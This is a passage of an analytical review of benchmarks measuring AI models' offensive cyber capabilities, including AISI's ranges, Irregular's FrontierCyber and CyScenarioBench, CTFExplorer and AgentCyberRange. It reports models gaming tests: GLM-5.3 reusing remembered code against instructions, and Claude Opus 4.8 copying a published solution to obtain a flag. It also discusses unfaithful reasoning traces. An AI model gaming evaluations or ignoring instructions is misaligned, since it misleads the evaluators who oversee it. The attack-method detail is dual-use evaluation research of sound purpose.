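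Because of a misconfiguration, the models began with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they had no login credentials. AISI says they effectively started from "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. The result is therefore poor evidence that the models could have broken in from outside.

It remains good evidence about what they can do once inside. The Last Ones also starts the agent with a foothold, so the mistake makes the two ranges more alike. AISI describes the mistake as affecting the models generally, and GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every attempt, so the extra access was not enough to solve the range. But it may have been necessary, and if the Astra models could not have found a route without it, the design was more secure than their perfect record suggests.

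### Reception and further tests

AISI had meant the range to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it on its first use. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. AISI has repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing. It calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because solving one range doesn't show the most that a model can do. If two models solve every completed run, Zero Energy can compare them only on time and cost.

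AISI thinks the results also support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. This is the top tier of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for rating dangerous capabilities. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is fairly direct evidence for that criterion, though the models had extra access at the start.

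The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", but not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The NCSC thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's security standards, but that such attacks would probably be detectable. The NCSC had reviewed Zero Energy's design, so it knows the range well but is not a wholly independent judge of its difficulty.

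AISI expects to test more models from other companies. It also plans a version of the range with two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. Comparing the Astra models' success rates from each would show how much their perfect record on 1 December depended on the misconfiguration, which gave them access the designers hadn't intended.

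## Real systems with unknown weaknesses: FrontierCyber and a cloud audit

Zero Energy was a single network that AISI had built for testing, although it had no planted route. Other tests target systems that people actually use. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, runs a benchmark called FrontierCyber on real phones, databases and other products. AISI has also tested several models on a copy of its own cloud platform. For many of these targets, nobody knew beforehand whether there was a way in.

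### Recall that passes for discovery

Testing an agent on a known weakness is convenient because the tester knows that the task has a solution. But the cause of a public weakness and its fix are usually public too, so a model can recall them as it can recall a write-up of a CTF task. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the post that introduces the benchmark, calls this "known-solution contamination". An agent in such a test may still reason, for instance when it adapts a known attack to an unusual system, but its score mixes reasoning with recall.

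OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case from ExploitBench, the test of known browser weaknesses on which Astra scored 100%. Astra had a description of one weakness and the code that fixed it, but couldn't turn the weakness into a working attack. It then recalled a different published weakness and built a working attack on that instead. Astra adapted after an attempt failed, but its new plan came from memory. OpenAI thinks such recall may have inflated the score.

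It is hard to say by how much. Astra's score fell to 39% on OpenAI's newer version of the test, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Part of Sol's fall came from a limit of 300 turns per run, and it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The two versions also seem to count success differently. ExploitBench gives full credit for a weakness if any of five attempts succeeds completely. The newer version has 20 weaknesses, and 39% of 20 is 7.8, which isn't a whole number, so the score is probably an average over attempts. An agent with a 39% chance on every weakness would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time:

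$$1-(1-0.39)^5 \approx 0.92$$

In practice, extra attempts would help less than this because some weaknesses are much harder than others. Still, the counting could explain a good part of Astra's fall.

Memory can also help an agent find a flaw that testers have planted. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Irregular inserted flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it had reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered copy to see what changed. Memory sometimes gave GLM-5.3 an early clue and sometimes only supported a finding it had already made.

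Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the code in training. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on remembered code, though Pogorelec gives no figure for them.

Astra still beats Sol by a wide margin on tests that leave little to recall. In SRE-Bench, agents must work out how privately developed programs behave without seeing their source code. Astra solved 88% of the tasks at the first attempt, against 56% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test of 22 targets in which all but one of the weaknesses were zero-days, which the software's maintainers didn't know about. Astra succeeded on ten targets and Sol on one. Recall may have inflated Astra's scores on older tests, but it is unlikely to explain the whole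 difference between the two models.

### How FrontierCyber works

Counting the new weaknesses that models find in real software is a poor way to compare models, although it would have let Irregular avoid the problem of recall. The count depends on which software somebody chose, when they looked, what tools they had and how lucky they were. A new weakness also doesn't always lead to a successful attack, because the faulty code may never run in normal use.

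FrontierCyber therefore uses real targets and sets the conditions around them. Each challenge has three parts. The environment is the system under attack, such as a physical phone, a router or a database. The objective is a specific result, such as reading a protected file. The configuration is the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget. Irregular doesn't plant weaknesses or tell the agent where to look or how to attack. It leaves the system's normal defences on where it can, though in at least one challenge it switched off a layer of browser protection.

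To check for success, Irregular hides a value that the agent can obtain only by reaching the objective. It also places markers that reveal partial progress. On a phone, for example, it may install an app whose unusual name the browser cannot legitimately access. If an agent confined to the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the objective. Experts review the runs that need interpretation, with help from a language model that Irregular has calibrated against the experts' grades.

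Some of Irregular's challenges use older software versions with known weaknesses, to test whether an agent can turn a known weakness into a working attack. Irregular labels these separately because they measure a different ability from challenges that require discovering a weakness, but its published results for Astra combine the two kinds.

The shortcut that GLM-5.3 used is much less useful on the up-to-date targets. Nobody has altered the software, so an agent that compares it with a remembered copy won't find a planted flaw. The agent may still know the program well, including the kinds of mistakes its developers have made before, but a human specialist would too.

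### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

FrontierCyber challenges have no known solutions, so Irregular has to predict how hard each one is. It bases its prediction on features of the target, including how readable the code is, how closely experts have examined it, how often people have found weaknesses in it, and how many steps an attack would probably need. It then sorts the challenges into four tiers. In its assessment of Astra, Irregular reports results for both models on the same version of the benchmark.

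| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones. If the tiers measured difficulty well, success would have fallen steadily from Easy to Hard.

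The reversal between Medium and Hard may be due to chance. Irregular doesn't publish the sizes of these tiers, but 43 Easy, 107 Medium and 69 Hard challenges would reproduce all the figures in the table. With tiers of about that size, a gap as large as Astra's would arise by chance about one time in five. That probability could be higher if the challenges are not independent. Irregular combines systems with objectives in a grid, so an agent that finds one weakness in a database might use it to solve several challenges.

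The tiers could also be wrong. A Medium target may contain no weakness that anyone could find in the time allowed, and so be impossible whatever its predicted score. Features that make software hard for people may matter less to a model, which can read a large, untidy program without tiring. And if the Hard tier contains more of the known weaknesses, models could have scored higher there by recalling them.

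Irregular accepts that a single predicted score can be inaccurate and recommends judging a model on the whole suite. This helps if the errors are random, but not if the method consistently mispredicts what is difficult for models. The rise from 34 solved challenges to 86 is therefore better evidence than the result for any one tier. Astra's 39% on Hard challenges doesn't show that it can solve a similar share of the problems that would test a human expert.

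The Elite result is also weak evidence of a ceiling, because there are only seven Elite challenges. A model with a 35% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about one time in twenty. But Irregular observed no successful attack on any fully hardened target, which makes a real ceiling more likely.

### Discovery and hypothesis testing on real targets

Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in the latest release of a widely used database. Finding them required research but not necessarily hypothesis testing, since an agent could instead read a whole program and check every part for familiar mistakes.

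One of Irregular's case studies provides better evidence. Astra had to alter text messages on an up-to-date phone from an app that had permission only to read them. It examined the relevant parts of the phone's software and found a possible weakness. It then tried to exploit the weakness on its own data, and moved on to the target message only after that worked. The trial would probably have failed if the guess had been wrong, so it tested a hypothesis.

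Models also chose where to look in another phone challenge. Irregular reports that they listed the components that might give them the access they needed, narrowed the list to a few candidates and then studied the code of each. The company compares this to how a human researcher works. But Irregular selected these examples, and it doesn't say how many runs looked like this or whether the failed runs looked different.

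OpenAI's own experts ran longer tests of Astra on hardened software. They supervised the model for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could use the web and up to 64 subagents, which work on parts of the task. It built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours.

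People prompted that change of plan, which makes it weaker evidence that Astra adapts on its own. Astra still had to make its attack work against protections it had not faced before, and repeating the original attack would presumably have failed. OpenAI's setup may explain why Astra succeeded here when Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. Astra had the source code, web access and a large team of subagents, while Irregular reported running its tests without public internet access.

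### CyScenarioBench and the measurement of planning

FrontierCyber challenges usually involve one product. In CyScenarioBench, Irregular's other main test, agents must carry out multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. Irregular says it tests "planning, adaptation, and recovery from intermediate failures", so its stated purpose comes closest to measuring how agents respond to what they learn.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains how the company builds a scenario from a real incident. The company records the decisions the attackers made and the constraints they faced, then arranges these as an attack tree, a diagram that shows what each step requires and which later steps it makes possible. It builds a new network around the tree and keeps the scenario private so that no write-up can reach a model's training data. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the agent, and simulated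 employees who may or may not believe what the agent tells them. Unlike in AISI's ranges, an agent may therefore have to deal with a response to its actions.

Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, while Sol completed six. If every scenario counts equally, Astra averaged about 66% on its nine and Sol 45% on its six, so Astra was also more reliable on the scenarios it could complete. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, which Pogorelec reports was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

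As with The Last Ones, these scores would also rise if the agent made fewer mistakes. If a scenario had ten equally hard steps, a 27% score like Sol's would require succeeding at each step about 88% of the time, and Astra's 59% would require about 95%. On Irregular's separate set of narrow tasks, average success in finding and exploiting weaknesses rose from 85% for Sol to 100% for Astra. Better technical skill could therefore explain most of the improvement on CyScenarioBench, even if planning did not improve.

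Irregular does record some of what agents do during a run, including wrong choices between branches, plans that lead to dead ends, poor troubleshooting, and actions that assume something impossible about the network. These records come much closer to measuring adaptation than a completion rate does. But Irregular describes its instruments for tracking errors over long runs as "coarse-grained", and its assessment of Astra gives only success rates for the benchmark.

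The company also rates how much planning a scenario demands. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out the formula it uses to score the difficulty of a scenario with *n* steps:

$$\text{SOLVE+} = \frac{P}{5} + \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the difficulty of step *i*, and *P* is a rating from 0 to 10 for planning and coordination across the whole operation. The exponentials make the hardest steps dominate the total, and planning can add at most two points. In a ten-step example based on the published methods of a Russian espionage group, *P* is 4.2, so planning contributes 0.84 of a total score of 5.4.

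These ratings are set before any model attempts the test and are based on what would be difficult for a person. A high *P* means a human attacker would need to plan, but a model might complete the same scenario either by planning or by trying each available branch until one worked.

Irregular's earlier report, *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, judged planning directly. It covers models up to November 2025 and says they struggled to keep up a cycle of observing, forming hypotheses and testing them. They were good at individual commands but often could not work out what to test next, or where to turn when a path was blocked. Scores have since risen a great deal on scenarios designed to require these abilities, so models have probably improved at them. Irregular could use the attack trees to check this more directly by publishing, for each run, how often the agent reached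 a dead end, how long it stayed there, and whether it used what it had learned to choose the next branch.

### Irregular's clients

Irregular earns money from companies whose models it tests. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it. When it announced $80 million of investment, Irregular (2025) said its annual revenue had reached millions of dollars. It worked with OpenAI on assessments of Sol and Astra, and OpenAI calls it one of its external testing partners.

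It isn't clear which way these ties would push the results, because a developer might welcome high scores as proof of progress or low ones as reassurance about safety. Sol and Astra come from the same client, so favouritism between clients can't explain the gap between them. Irregular also reported that Astra was hardly better than Sol at evading detection, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. A more practical problem is that outsiders can't check the results by rerunning CyScenarioBench, because its scenarios are kept private to protect them from contamination.

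Readers must also rely on Irregular's account of how it isolated its tests, and that isolation has failed before. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had live internet access in an Irregular test environment that was supposed to be offline, and that neither company had noticed. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that tests of OpenAI and Meta models had the same fault. Irregular said in August that it had no open issues, but declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. Internet access would matter most for challenges with known weaknesses, where an agent could look up a solution, since a zero-day would have no write-up to find.

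### AISI's audit of its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used several leading models to look for mistakes in the setup of AISI's own research platform. They worked on a staging copy, which had the same defences as the live platform but no real data. Nobody had planted weaknesses for the models to find, and the platform's code was private, so a write-up of its weaknesses is very unlikely to have been in any model's training data.

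The exercise assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access to one machine. The agents' goals were to gain permissions they shouldn't have, to reach other researchers' data or to obtain credentials. AISI tried three methods, which gave people different amounts of work:

- A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code, and engineers checked its reports afterwards.
- An agent probed the staging copy on its own, after staff had built a test harness for it.
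- A security researcher worked with an agent, approved each of its actions before it ran, and followed up the most promising leads by hand.

Both methods that used the running system found a previously unknown misconfiguration. By chaining five independent steps, an ordinary user could exploit it to reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI has since fixed the problem.

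One model found the chain for under £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens. Neither figure includes staff time. The autonomous agent did find the misconfiguration, so a model can do this without a person choosing its leads. But AISI doesn't say whether the run that cost under £150 was autonomous or had a researcher's help, so the cost without that help is less certain.

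A chain of five steps on an unfamiliar platform is good evidence of research, because the agent had to find out how the parts of this system fitted together. The platform runs on Amazon's widely used cloud, so general knowledge of cloud services would have helped, but that knowledge alone would not have revealed a combination of settings specific to AISI.

The comparison between methods also suggests that it matters whether an agent can test its guesses. The source-code review produced the most reports labelled "high" or "critical", but many described problems that were less serious than labelled or that nobody could exploit. In some cases, another part of the code already dealt with the problem, and the model had not checked. This method was the easiest to start, but it took the most human time because experienced engineers had to sort through the reports. Methods that let the agent test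 ideas on the running system gave more conclusive results. They also involved more human preparation, so testing may not be the only reason they did better.

In AISI's monitoring, a basic commercial alert system flagged nothing, but a more advanced one detected unexpected traffic and the agents' repeated attempts to take on credentials. Some of the agents' progress may therefore have come from persistence rather than adaptation. AISI doesn't report what the agents changed between attempts or how many runs found nothing.

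## Choosing among many targets with and without hints

AISI's staff chose the platform for their cloud audit and set the agents' goals in advance. Most of the other tests so far also pointed the agent at a single network or product. A real attacker often has many targets and has to decide which to pursue and when to give up on one. In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) tried to test these decisions by running 40 vulnerable web services side by side without telling the agent which to attack. Other researchers have measured how much better agents do when told where to look.

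### Forty services at once

The services are CTF web puzzles from six sources, and each puzzle has one hidden flag. The agent isn't told what is running or what weaknesses exist, so it has to explore before it can attack. Some sources, such as Google's CTF, are public, so a model may have memorized some of the solutions.

The harness made many of the choices that the benchmark was meant to test. It scanned the machine, queued every service it found, and sent teams of agents to several services at a time, so no agent had to decide which service to try next. A team stopped when it found a flag, ran out of budget or triggered a rule for giving up. The model had some influence over how long its team stayed on a service, because each agent reviewed its progress after using 50% and 80% of its budget and could ask for more.

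Rani and colleagues tested six models. Precision is the share of submitted flags that were correct, and recall is the share of all 40 flags that the model recovered.

| Model | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | Services explored | Efficiency as printed | Efficiency recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 84.6% | 27.5% | 40 | 64.5% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 100% | 20% | 40 | 21.1% | 20% |
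| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 87.5% | 17.5% | 31 | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 100% | 17.5% | 40 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 71.4% | 12.5% | 29 | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 5 | 71.4% | 12.5% | 40 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Exploration efficiency is the share of explored targets that the agent solved:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{targets solved}}{\text{targets explored}}$$

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7 of the 31 services it explored (22.6%), and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 40 (27.5%). The paper lists Gemini's rate as 64.5% and presents it as a sign that Gemini explores unusually well. With the recomputed rate, Gemini's lead over Opus 4.5 shrinks from 42 percentage points to five. DeepSeek's printed rate would fit 8 solved services out of 38, not 8 out of 40. The paper also reports perfect precision for Opus 4.5, although one of its eight flags was wrong.

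Even with the right numbers, efficiency is a poor measure of how well a model chooses targets. If a model explores all 40 services, its efficiency equals its recall. The two differ only when a model skips some services, and then stopping early can raise its efficiency, since an agent that solved one easy service and quit would score 100%.

The paper also measures redundancy, the share of an agent's observations that repeat earlier ones. It was below 5% for every model and zero for Gemini and DeepSeek. The agents therefore rarely repeated themselves, but this doesn't show that they adapted, because an agent working through a fixed checklist wouldn't repeat itself either.

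The ranking of the models is also uncertain. If two models were equally good and their results were independent, one would still beat the other by a margin as large as 11 flags to 5 about one time in six. Rani and colleagues leave measuring how much results vary between repeated runs to future work.

### How agents label what they learn

Rani and colleagues measure more than flags by asking the agent to submit what it learns during the run. Each submission has one label for the type of evidence and another for the stage of the attack. The stages, numbered 0 to 4, are identifying a service, listing its features, identifying a weakness, exploiting it, and demonstrating the impact.

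| Evidence type | What the agent is claiming |
|---|---|
| Observation | Raw data it has not yet interpreted |
| Hypothesis | An explanation it has not tested |
| Finding | A fact it has confirmed by analysis |
| Working proof | An attack that runs |
| Impact | Damage it has demonstrated |

An agent that suspects a weakness would submit a stage 2 hypothesis, then a stage 2 finding if it confirms the suspicion.

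Each submission becomes a point in a graph. In one mode, the software asks the agent which earlier finding made the new one possible and links the two. A link can run from one service to another if the agent reports using what it learned from the first to attack the second. After the run, a second model, which the paper calls an oracle, compares the submissions with a reference solution and marks each stage of the attack as covered, partly covered or not covered. This means an agent that understood a target but never reached the flag can get some credit.

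These records are almost enough for a grader to identify a hypothesis test. A hypothesis linked to a later finding suggests that the agent made a guess and then checked it. However, the scheme has no label for a refuted guess. An agent could report a refutation as a finding, but a grader who counted labels would see the guesses that worked and miss most of those that failed. Refuted guesses are more useful for judging adaptation because they should lead to a change of plan.

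The paper reports the size of each graph but not the oracle's scores or the number of links between services. GPT-5.2 recovered 7 flags with 1,569 submissions and 1,529 links, while DeepSeek V4 Pro recovered 8 with 120 submissions and 44 links. A large graph evidently doesn't mean a successful investigation, and may only mean that the model reports more of what it does.

The labelling may also change how agents behave. They can consult the graph during a run, which gives them extra memory, and having to submit hypotheses may lead them to form more. The oracle could also score an agent badly for solving a puzzle by an unexpected route, because it compares the agent's work with a reference solution.

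### Failed guesses and handovers

Rani and colleagues describe how the system handled failed guesses when GPT-5.2 attacked a service that displays the time. The first agent found an input that looked unsafe, and a supervisor, another model in the harness, put its confidence in that guess at 55%. The next agent ran a test that supported the guess, and the supervisor raised its confidence to 75%. Later agents worked out what kind of filter was blocking them, and the fifth tried the common bypasses without success. A critic, also a model in the harness, then suggested bypasses that no agent had tried. The sixth agent used one of them to recover the flag. The whole attack cost about $4.

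This sequence includes hypothesis tests and changes of plan based on evidence. But the supervisor set each new agent's task and the critic came up with the winning idea, so the adaptation came from the whole system. According to the paper, no single agent could have solved the puzzle on its small budget. The critic wasn't a reliable judge, since it decided that the sixth agent had imagined its success after the benchmark had already accepted the flag.

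Handovers rarely worked this well. In a separate experiment with budgets, GPT-5.2 used 30 agents in total on the 25 services it solved, so at least 20 of those services must have needed only one agent. It used another 122 agents on the remaining 15 services and solved none of them. The paper concludes that agents respond to uncertainty by calling in more agents instead of revising their guesses.

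The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The harness starts a new agent when the last one fails, so unsolved services will use more agents even if each agent revises its guesses sensibly. The services that the first agent fails to solve are also likely to be the hardest. The experiment does show that notes about earlier failures were seldom enough to make an attack succeed, and that larger budgets didn't reliably help. GPT-5.2 solved between 22 and 25 services across three budget settings, and it solved the most with the smallest budget per agent.

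These totals are hard to reconcile with the main table, where GPT-5.2 solved only seven. Some of the results may date from an earlier version of the paper. Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub (2026), a site that tracks such tests, lists a February version called *CyberExplorer* with five models and a top score of 42.5%, compared with the 27.5% in the current table.

The 40 services are unrelated puzzles, so the main test gives agents little reason to link one service to another. Rani and colleagues therefore added two small attacks in which a public service leads to a hidden one, with five flags in all. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each recovered two flags, the other four models each recovered one, and no model submitted a wrong flag. The models could usually break into a visible service but seldom got as far as using that access to find the hidden one.

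### Hints about where to look

Two agents may do equally well with directions but very differently without them. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentCyberRange* by giving agents the same tasks with three levels of information. Their benchmark, released in June, has a web part and a network part. The web part contains 110 weaknesses in 15 real applications, including 36 that the researchers added. The network part has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of which are not involved in the intended attacks.

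| Hint level | Web tasks | Network tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Address of the application | Address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also the pages that contain weaknesses | Also a map of the network |
| 2 | Also the type of each weakness | Also specific weaknesses, such as known flaws or places where credentials have leaked |

In the network part, the agent receives only an address and has to break into the first machine itself, unlike in The Last Ones. Liu and colleagues call this part "post-exploitation", although the term suggests that the agent already has a foothold.

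The researchers tested six models, each in a coding harness such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. They allowed 150 steps for each web application and 500 for each network, with a two-hour limit. The table gives average success over three attempts.

| Model | Web, level 0 | Web, level 1 | Web, level 2 | Network, level 0 | Network, level 1 | Network, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
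| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 32.1% | 33.0% | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 20.6% | 23.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 21.5% | 20.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 14.8% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

On the web tasks, GPT-5.5 doubled its score once it knew which pages to examine, and knowing the type of weakness added less than one percentage point. We can make a rough estimate of how often it found the right page by itself. Suppose that it can exploit the same share of weaknesses whether it finds the page or reads about it in a hint. Then

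$$\text{share found} \approx \frac{\text{success without hints}}{\text{success with locations}} = \frac{16.1}{32.1} \approx 0.50$$

GPT-5.5 found about half of the weaknesses it could have exploited, Claude Opus 4.7 found 71%, and Kimi K2.6 found 25%. These figures reflect more than search skill, because the hint also saves steps, which matters when the agent has only 150 for a whole application, and tells the agent how many weaknesses to expect.

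Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the weaknesses two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six interactions away. This fits the idea that agents don't explore deeply enough, though deeper weaknesses may also be harder to exploit.

Even when it was given the page and the type of weakness, GPT-5.5 failed about two times in three. The agent still has to work out which input on the page matters and how to use it.

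On the network tasks, the map made almost no difference to GPT-5.5, and three other models did somewhat worse with it. The large gain came from the level 2 hint, which lists the actual weaknesses. A map shows an agent where the machines are, but most have no usable weakness, and Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted many steps on those machines. Agents may therefore mainly need to know which machines are worth attacking. However, the level 2 hint helps with the attack as well as with the choice of machine. A hint that listed only the vulnerable machines, without their weaknesses, would separate the two effects.

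The level 0 prompt for the network tasks also contains guidance. It includes instructions to test the entry points, take over the first machine, look for further machines from there and repeat, along with a warning against spending equal effort on decoys. Agents can follow this plan instead of devising their own, so the results without hints may overstate how well these models organise an attack.

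Repeated attempts can partly make up for a missing hint. Across three attempts without hints, GPT-5.5 found 28.2% of the web weaknesses at least once, not far below the 32.1% it averaged in a single attempt when given their locations. Of the 31 weaknesses it found without hints, 14 turned up in only one of the three attempts, so where the agent looks seems to depend a good deal on chance.

The attacks contain some good evidence of research. In one network, GPT-5.5 set aside several unpromising services, took over a machine, recovered a password from it and used the password to enter another system. In a different network, agents took over a company wiki but didn't search it properly for the credentials that would have led them further. None of the six models completed that attack without hints, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing.

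GPT-5.5 also discovered a previously unknown weakness in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images. It earned no credit because the automatic scoring counts only weaknesses on the benchmark's list, so the score misses some real discoveries.

GPT-5.5 does far better on CVE-Bench, a test of 40 serious web weaknesses, where Doroshenko lists its score as 93.1%. The gap between 93.1% and 16.1% shows that a high score on known weaknesses is a poor guide to performance in an open-ended search. It doesn't measure how much the need to explore lowers scores, because the two tests also differ in their applications and scoring.

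### Newer models and other kinds of hint

Newer models are clearly better at finding a route. GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, which gives no directions, and both Astra models found their own way through Zero Energy. But neither test compared performance with and without hints, so the results don't show whether following a route is still much easier than finding one.

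*VAST* (Wan, 2026) tested GLM-5.3, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without hints in November. Each target gives the agent a list of its addresses and inputs, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. The hard part is the workflow, a series of actions the agent has to complete in the right order before it can reach the weakness. With only the list, the models succeeded in 12 of 90 runs. This rose to 14 with a generic hint and 76 with a full guide to the workflow.

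The weaknesses themselves weren't the main obstacle. In another of Wan's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved seven of nine targets without the added workflow and none with it. More time didn't solve the problem for the other two models, Grok 4.7 and GLM-5.3. Each solved one of the nine targets when allowed up to 500 turns, and each ended all its failed runs itself before reaching that limit.

These agents could follow the procedure but rarely worked it out themselves. Still, Wan accepts that the list may not contain enough information to discover every required action, so even a careful investigator could fail. On a separate target, the models succeeded in 0 of 18 runs when the service hid some components, and in 18 of 18 once it listed them. They also succeeded in 88 of 126 runs on targets that didn't use the shared workflow software, so part of their difficulty may be specific to that software.

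A correct hint can also make an agent perform worse. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared a useful hint with an irrelevant placebo message of the same length. The agent had to find a value, complete eight other actions and then use the value again. The hint explained which services used which protocol, but not where to find the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% with the placebo. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash did worse with the hint, finding the value in 79.1% of runs, compared with 98.9% with the placebo.

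Each comparison used about 90 matched pairs of runs, so chance is very unlikely to explain either result. The experiment doesn't show why the newer model did worse, but the hint may have drawn it away from an approach it would have found unaided. The gain from a hint depends on the model as well as the task, so the gaps that Liu and colleagues measured may not hold for later models.

Shao and colleagues also tested adaptation more directly by blocking an agent's preferred route and leaving another one open. The two Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in all 30 runs, including those with a blocked route. This shows that they could change plans, although the designers had supplied the alternative. In a related task, the preferred route first gave an ambiguous result. Trying it again would have worked in one version of the task and given another ambiguous result in the other. None of the 20 runs reached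 the point where the two versions differed, because the agents generally switched routes after the first ambiguous result. They adapted without testing whether they needed to. This was sensible when another route was available, but it could lead an attacker to abandon the only route that works.

### What a trace can show about a decision

When an agent labels a statement as a hypothesis, or names the finding that led to its next step, it is describing its own decision, and that description may be wrong. An agent could choose an attack and then write a hypothesis to justify it, and the graph in CTFExplorer would look the same as if the hypothesis had come first.

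Research on written reasoning suggests that this is a real concern. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when models settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in their written reasoning. Across nine open-weight models, the two often didn't match, most commonly because the model went on reasoning after settling on an answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models' reasoning influences their answers but that they don't acknowledge this influence. This finding is directly relevant to CTFExplorer's links, which depend on the agent's own account of what influenced it.

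There is also evidence for trusting written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work which found that when a model needs reasoning to do a task, the reasoning tends to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason are substantially more faithful than others, and notes that faithfulness varies with the model and the task. A long attack probably favours faithful reasoning, because an agent can't easily keep track of every result and dead end without writing some of them down. But this applies to notes the agent uses later, and much less to labels it adds because the benchmark requires them.

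*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that researchers who use traces as evidence of reasoning should test whether those traces reflect how the model makes decisions. CTFExplorer's published results don't include such a test.

Some of the same researchers have since relied on actions instead. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,056 flags that six newer models had recovered from older puzzles. Two judge models labelled each step from the agent's action and the system's response, without using the agent's explanation. For 72.9% of the flags, the agent had carried out a real attack before the flag appeared. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning alone. The remaining 16.2% had neither a prior attack nor confirmed reasoning to support them.

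Most of the unsupported flags were exposed where the agent could read them. Only 17 came from memory or an outside source. In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag. On Cybench, 31% of recovered flags were unsupported, the highest share of the four benchmarks.

Security researchers who checked a sample of 92 runs agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was real and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack had taken place. A keyword search of the command that revealed the flag was almost useless as a shortcut, marking 28.2% of the supported flags as suspicious and 29% of the unsupported ones. Whether the same command reflects careful analysis or luck depends on what came before it in the run.

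A record of actions can therefore show that an attack took place, and often what the agent knew at the time, but it can't fully show why the agent chose one action over another. Shao and colleagues therefore treat any pattern they see in a trace as a hypothesis to test. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved only 5 of 15 runs. The traces showed that in nine of the ten failures it had never found the value it had to reuse, so the problem in those runs wasn't forgetting the value, as it had first seemed. The traces also suggested that the agent was trying the wrong kind of service, and the experiment with the hint and the placebo confirmed that this contributed to the failures.

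CTFExplorer could test its links in a similar way. If an agent reports that one finding led it to attack a particular service, researchers could restart the run several times from just before that decision with the finding removed. If the agent still attacked the service just as often, the finding probably wasn't the reason for its choice.

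## Where long attempts go wrong: a study of 200 failed runs

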